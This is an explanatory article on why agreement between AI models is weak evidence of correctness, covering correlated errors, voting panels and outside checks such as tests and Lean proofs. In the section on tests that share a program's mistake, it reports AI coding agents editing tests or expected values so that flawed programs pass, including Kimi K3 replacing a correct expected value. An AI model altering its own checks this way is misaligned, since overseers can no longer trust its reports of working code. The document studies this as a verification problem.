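Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance will always pass a check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A model also passes if it gives a 90% chance that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a 10% chance that it isn't, though the capital is Canberra.

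*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how many shared errors a check for contradictions misses. Pairs of models judged opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones, and the check misses the error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30 and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset, while the remaining shared errors were consistent and went undetected.

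### How often different models make the same mistake

The largest change is to ask another model. The best evidence on how much this helps is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, where each question had four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

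Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some questions mislead nearly every model. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all gave wrong answers to the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On some of these, the wrong answers were about as scattered as random choices, and on others all 37 models chose the same wrong option. A mistake in the answer key could also explain that agreement.

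These figures may be compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that one model's self-consistent errors seldom recurred in another. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and all of their questions were multiple choice. A second model may often correctly answer questions that the first got wrong, but choose the same plausible wrong option when it does fail.

Shared errors also distort grading by a second model. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answers.

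Choosing a model from another company reduces the overlap, though often not by much. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept shares p and q of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is then

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues used small classifiers that read the models' internal activity, and measured an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. At those correlations, both checkers would accept 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims. Changing family therefore removes less than two percentage points, while reducing each checker's error rate from 20% to 15% at a correlation of 0.36 would remove about three. In their data, changing family reduced the share of false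 claims accepted by both only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the share rose slightly.

### When a vote loses to its best member

*Nine Judges* tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer among 100 people counted as correct. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tests, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best member. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, probably because the best models tend to fail on the same hard items.

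People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Manrique and colleagues conclude that models share misconceptions and that voting therefore doesn't help.

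The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models, which averaged 74.6%. It lost to the top four partly because it counted answers from the weakest models, which scored below 60%, equally with those from the strongest. Someone with no labelled questions doesn't know which model is best, and a vote protects them from picking a bad one.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is no evidence that a better way of combining the answers could come close to 98%.

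### When a mixed panel wins

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found much larger gains in competition mathematics. Four models from different families each gave one answer to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and their vote was right on 70.0% of them. A vote among 32 samples from one of those models, Qwen3-235B, was right on 43.3%. Across five benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families.

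Part of the 27-point gain came from adding stronger models, since removing Qwen3-235B raised the panel's accuracy to 77%. Liu made a fairer comparison by repeating each of the four models in turn and averaging the results. The mixed panel beat that average by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. The panel answered only 37% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. Liu's prompts or grading may have lowered the scores, because one panel member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 63% in Ding's small check.

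Liu's results are compatible with those from Colombian law because Liu mainly compares the vote with repeats of one model, while Manrique and colleagues compare it with the best of 15. Liu also states that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

What agreement between models shows also depends on the type of question. Liu's four models never all gave the same wrong answer on AIME, where different mistakes rarely lead to the same answer, but they did on 14.3% of questions in the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.

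### More accurate, but harder to read

Liu also found that agreement within the mixed panel predicted which answers were right less accurately than agreement between repeats of one model. On AIME 2024, its AUROC was 0.10 to 0.13 lower. Liu describes the repeats as better calibrated, although AUROC measures ranking, not calibration.

A panel of different models can be more accurate than one model asked repeatedly, yet its answers can be harder to interpret. In a hypothetical example with 100 questions, one model answers each question three times, and three different models answer each question once.

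| | One model, three samples | Three models, one sample each |
|---|---|---|
| Right, all three agree | 40 | 40 |
| Right, two agree | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong, two agree | 50 | 25 |
| Wrong, all three agree | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy of the vote | 40% | 70% |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single model always gets the problems it can solve right and usually gives varying answers to the rest, so a split vote always means a wrong answer. The mixed panel also solves 30 problems that only two of its members can solve. These raise its accuracy, but the vote on them splits two to one, as it does on many of the problems the panel gets wrong.

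The mixed panel's unanimous answers are still more reliable in this example, with 89% right compared with 80%. Someone who accepts only unanimous answers would do better with the panel, even though its AUROC is lower.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote decides between the programs' outputs. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

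Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

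The shared faults came from ways of thinking that seemed natural. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer keeps only a few digits. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Forgetting this caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another that used a different method, but the first program also failed every time the second did.

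Liu found similar causes when checking the six GPQA-Diamond questions on which all four models had agreed on an answer marked wrong. Two of the six answers were right but in a different format from the expected answer. In one of the four real errors, every model gave an energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, when the expected answer was per gram.

Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to try N-version programming again now that AI makes programs easy to write. In Liu's test, programs passed 95.2% of the time when all the models' programs gave the same outputs on a shared set of inputs, and 52.9% when the outputs differed.

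### Measuring shared errors on labelled questions

How much a change reduces shared errors depends on the models and the questions, so anyone relying on one should measure its effect on their own labelled questions, as with an agreement threshold. The estimate in *Nine Judges* stabilised at about 200 questions, and Liu recommends using a few hundred.

Suppose a firm has 400 such questions. Model A gets 80 wrong and model B gets 60 wrong. The firm wants to know whether to check A's answers with a second sample from A or with one from B, so it tries both.

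| | A twice | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 312 | 300 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 60 | 28 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 12 | 12 |
| One right, one wrong | 16 | 60 |
| Correlation between errors | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 16% | 9% |

If A and B failed independently, they would both be wrong on 12 questions (400 × 0.20 × 0.15). They are both wrong on 40, so they clearly tend to fail on the same questions. B is still a much better check than a second sample of A, because it leaves about half as many errors undetected. However, A and B disagree on 72 questions, compared with 28 for two samples of A, and someone has to settle each disagreement.

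The number of matching wrong answers matters most to the firm, because checking for agreement misses these errors. The firm also needs enough of them to estimate their rate precisely. With 28 errors among 328 matching answers, the true rate could plausibly be between 6 and 12%.

A shuffle test shows whether joint errors could be a coincidence. The firm randomly reassigns B's right and wrong results among the questions, which keeps B's error rate but breaks any link with A's results, and then counts the joint errors again. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) repeats this 3,000 times and treats a panel as risky only if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce as many joint errors as the real data. It also requires the average correlation to be above 0.15, and unanimous errors to be more than 1.5 times as common as they would be if the models erred independently. When three small models judged false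 claims, all three accepted claims with an altered number 3.13 times as often as independent errors would predict, and claims with an altered name 18.13 times as often.

Models can fail the shuffle test just because they all find the same questions hard. *Nine Judges* therefore shuffles results only among questions of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them. Counting identical wrong answers separately also helps, because difficulty alone doesn't necessarily lead two models to the same mistake.

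With more than two models, the firm can average the correlations over all pairs and put the result into the formula for the effective number of samples. It should also compare the panel's vote with its best single member, using one set of questions to pick that member and another to make the comparison.

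## Using evidence from outside the model

Different models share many errors, so they can agree on a wrong answer. An outside check compares the answer with something that doesn't depend on the model's judgment, such as the output of a program or the text of a law report. If the answer is wrong, it should conflict with that evidence, even if the model repeats the same answer every time.

In the earlier example of a model that was right 63% of the time and usually repeated its errors, a second matching answer raised the chance of being right only to 70%. If the user instead runs a test that passes every right answer and one in ten wrong answers, a pass raises the odds that the answer is right tenfold, from 1.7:1 to 17:1, which is a 94% chance. The test can work just as well on errors that the model makes in every sample, as long as whatever causes those errors doesn't also affect the test.

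### What each kind of check leaves open

Running a program is often the quickest outside check. If the model writes its solution to the jacket problem as code, the computer will multiply 60 by 1.25 correctly, whatever result the model predicted. But if the code adds 60 and 20 instead, the computer will do that correctly too, so someone still has to know what the program should do.

Tests compare the program's output with an expected result. They work best when someone other than the program's author wrote them from the task description, but they cover only the cases that person thought of. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used a larger set of tests to identify wrong programs for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and measured how many of them passed the original tests. Of the wrong programs, 1.5% passed for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger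 models probably make a larger share of their mistakes in unusual cases, which a short set of tests leaves out.

Looking up a source works only if the user finds the right text. A search for *Varghese* by its docket number would have led to a real but unrelated case. Even when a case exists, the model may have misquoted it, or a higher court may have overturned it. And if a website copied its claim from a chatbot, looking the claim up there only repeats the chatbot's answer.

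A measurement can expose a mistake that the model, a textbook and the user all share. If a model calculates how far a shelf will sag under 20 kilos, the user can put that weight on the shelf and measure the sag. The result holds for that shelf and load, and doesn't show how far the shelf will sag after five years.

A proof checker verifies every logical step of a proof written in a formal language, so it covers all cases, not just a few examples. It can't verify that the theorem is the one people had in mind.

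### Tests that share the program's mistake

A test that an AI writes for its own program can look like an outside check without being one. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied this in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, using tasks from finite element analysis, in which engineers divide an object into small pieces and calculate how each one deforms. AI agents wrote programs for 17 of these tasks and could run and revise them before submitting. The researchers compared the programs' outputs with those of reference programs.

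In 249 cases, an agent submitted a program that failed this comparison. All of these agents had checked their work in some way. The table shows what was wrong with the checks. The shares add up to more than 100% because many cases had several faults.

| Fault in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 failures |
|---|---|
| They left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% |
| They relied on general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
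| They shared an unvalidated assumption or error with the program | 28.5% |
| The agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the program after its last test | 6.0% |
| They were too loose to detect a meaningful error | 4.4% |

These shares are approximate because AI models assigned the labels and three initial judges fully agreed on only 104 cases. They also cover only failures, so 28.5% isn't the chance that an agent's test has the same error as its program.

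In one case, Kimi K3 had to calculate the stress in a metal bar stretched too far to spring back completely. It misinterpreted a material parameter in the program and used the same misinterpretation to work out the expected results for its tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of five independent checks.

A common confusion shows how this can happen, here with invented numbers. A metal bar springs back fully from any stretch up to 0.1%, where the stress reaches 200 megapascals. Beyond that, part of the stretch is permanent and the metal hardens. The task is to find the stress at a stretch of 0.3%, given a hardening parameter of 50,000 megapascals, which means the rise in stress per unit of permanent stretch.

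Suppose the model applies the parameter to all the stretch beyond 0.1%. Its program then gives 200 + 50,000 × 0.002 = 300 megapascals. The model uses the same formula to calculate the expected result, gets 300, and the test passes. In fact only 0.16% of the stretch is permanent, so the right answer is 200 + 50,000 × 0.0016 = 280. (The other 0.14% is elastic, and at 200 megapascals for each 0.1% it also gives 280.)

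The computer carried out both calculations correctly, so running the test again would give the same results. A worked example from a textbook would give 280 and expose the error, but only if the bar in the example was stretched far enough to harden. At a stretch of 0.05%, the bar hasn't begun to harden, so both readings of the parameter give 100 megapascals.

On another task, Kimi K3 started with a correct expected value for the stress, but its program produced a different result. Kimi K3 then replaced the expected value with a calculation that agreed with the program, which later failed three of five independent checks. An agent should therefore not be able to edit the tests that decide whether its work is acceptable.

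Hamdi and colleagues also tried having a second agent write the tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the task description and decided when to submit. The tester could run each program but couldn't see its source code or the first agent's conversation. The estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote a program in one go, without running it. The researchers didn't test either model as a single agent that could run its code, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from separating the roles.

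A second model is only partly an outside check, because it may misread the task in the same way. Of 85 programs, the tester approved 6 that were wrong. Its tests are more independent when they rest on a physical principle. When the roles were reversed and Astra tested Fable's programs, one program matched an exact solution almost perfectly, but Astra still found errors in it. In one test, Astra shifted an object's whole boundary by the same distance. Every point inside should have moved by that distance too, but one didn't, and Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative.

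### A proof that needs no vote

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. Since 1965, the standard method has taken about N log N operations for N data points. OpenAI proved that, if each weighted sum of two values counts as one operation, about N√(log N) operations are enough and no method can use substantially fewer. For a million points, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5.

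OpenAI also supplied the main results in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program within it, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. This check does not depend on agreement between samples. If a model fails 999 times and then produces one proof that the kernel accepts, the theorem is proved, even though a majority vote would have discarded that proof.

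Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that a blogger known as Ikesan rebuilt the proof within a day. Ikesan found no unfinished steps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. When Ikesan changed the logarithm's exponent from 1/2 to 1/3, the check rejected the altered statement.

Lean has a placeholder for unfinished steps that lets a file compile with part of the proof missing, so a compiled proof still has to be checked for it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs from one test because they relied on the placeholder. Lean's *Comparator* tool guards against this. It takes a trusted file with the statement and a separate file with the proof, then confirms that both have the same statement, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it.

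Someone still has to check that the trusted statement matches what people meant. The documentation for Lean's tool gives the example of a challenge to find a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver could answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the proof would be valid but useless.

Maier compared OpenAI's formal statements about the Fourier transform with the paper and found that they matched. The theorem covers the number of operations but not the time a computer spends moving data, so someone would have to write a new program and time it to find out whether it runs faster.

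Formal statements can contain errors that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give a worse example from a problem about the smallest period of a sequence. The statement required that no smaller number be a period but did not exclude zero, which counts as a period of every sequence. No sequence could meet this requirement, so a solver could prove any claim about sequences that met it. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems, their programs found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, some of them duplicates.

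Asking a model to review a statement again may not reveal that it is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026), an account of a project to write statistical theory in Lean, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI. The agent kept restructuring the impossible proofs until a person found counterexamples. The project now recommends rechecking the statement whenever a proof stays unfinished for a long time.

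Checking the statements takes far less reading than checking the proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that the statements made up only 0.263% of the Lean code for ten proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026. But the statements used 218 definitions written for the release instead of the standard library's, and a reader has to compare each definition with its usual meaning. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert had done so.

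A Lean proof also doesn't confirm the written proof beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which shows that the theorem is true but doesn't make the user's argument for it correct.

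The same researchers found mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five. The researchers claim only that Lean hasn't checked the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

Many AI proofs still come without this kind of check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October had a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs. According to the repository's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

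### Many attempts and one check

Repeated attempts and outside checks work well together, because more attempts raise the chance that at least one is right, and the check can pick it out. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) showed this with SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with tests for each repair. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, repaired 15.9% of the faults in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time repaired 43% in one attempt. The 56% assumes the user has the benchmark's tests to pick out the correct repairs.

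Without such a check, much of the benefit disappears. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem included a right answer for 98% of the problems, but Iyengar reports that majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%.

Most real checks fall between a vote and a perfect test. Iyengar derives a formula for a system that submits a random answer from those that pass. If each attempt is right with probability p, every right answer passes, and a share f of wrong answers passes too, then the chance that an attempt passes is

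s = p + f(1 − p)

and after N independent attempts, the chance of submitting a right answer is

(p ÷ s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The first part of the formula is the share of passing answers that are right, which stays the same with more attempts. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes. The table applies the formula to a problem that the model solves in 10% of attempts. It includes the lowest and highest pass rates that Iyengar measured for wrong HumanEval programs.

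| Share of wrong answers that pass | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5% | 10% | 62% | 88% |
| 10% | 10% | 46% | 53% |
| 31% | 10% | 26% | 26% |

If the test passes 10% of wrong answers, even a million attempts would give a right answer only 53% of the time. Lowering that rate to 5% would raise the limit to 69%, so beyond about ten attempts, improving the test helps more than sampling further.

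An imperfect check is least reliable on hard problems, which also need the most attempts. If the model solves a problem in only 1% of attempts, and the check passes all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, about nine in ten of the answers that pass are wrong. An answer that passes after many failures is therefore less likely to be correct than one that passes on an easy problem.

Checks can also reject right answers. In another of Iyengar's comparisons, an AI checker assessed software repairs, and the system submitted only those it approved. With one attempt per fault, this lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had nothing else to submit when the checker rejected a good repair.

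Once an answer has passed a check, it also has to replace the wrong one everywhere. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) models 16 shared records, 14 of them wrong. Agents keep updating the records to match the majority of three chosen at random. Correcting nine records at random is enough, on average, to put the wrong ones in the minority. But it takes 23 corrections to reach a 95% chance that the right value eventually wins, because some corrections land on records that are already right, and random updates can restore the wrong majority. Writing the checked value to every record at once avoids the problem.

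### Tasks with no ready check

A research proposal has no answer key, and its results may take years to arrive. Developers often use other AI models to judge such work, but a judge's approval is another opinion, and models can share mistakes. Iyengar examined verdicts from eight AI judges on MATH-500, which has known answers. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference on MATH-500 and added 1.2 to 4.8 points of accuracy on GPQA's science questions. Such a gain can't be measured for research proposals without known answers.

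Reviewers usually begin with the parts of a proposal they can check. Suppose the proposal is for a trial comparing a drug with a placebo in 30 patients per group, with an expected effect of half a standard deviation. By the usual formula, the trial would detect such an effect less than half the time, and would need about 64 patients per group for an 80% chance. Reviewers can also read the cited papers, ask for a small pilot, and find out whether someone has already done the study.

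To judge questions such as whether research is worth doing, funders often ask several experts to score a proposal separately, ideally before they see each other's scores or an AI's verdict. Experts can share mistakes too, but they can point to specific faults that others can examine. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's attempts in an earlier exercise seemed likely to be correct until expert criticism led to a reassessment. It also recommends checking each criticism against the manuscript before counting it as evidence of a fault.

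Reviewers can write down predictions, such as a 30% chance that a pilot will find an effect, so that a funder can test their judgements later. A single result is weak evidence for or against a 30% prediction, but after fifty proposals the funder can see how often the effects appeared and whether the experts or the AI predicted them better.
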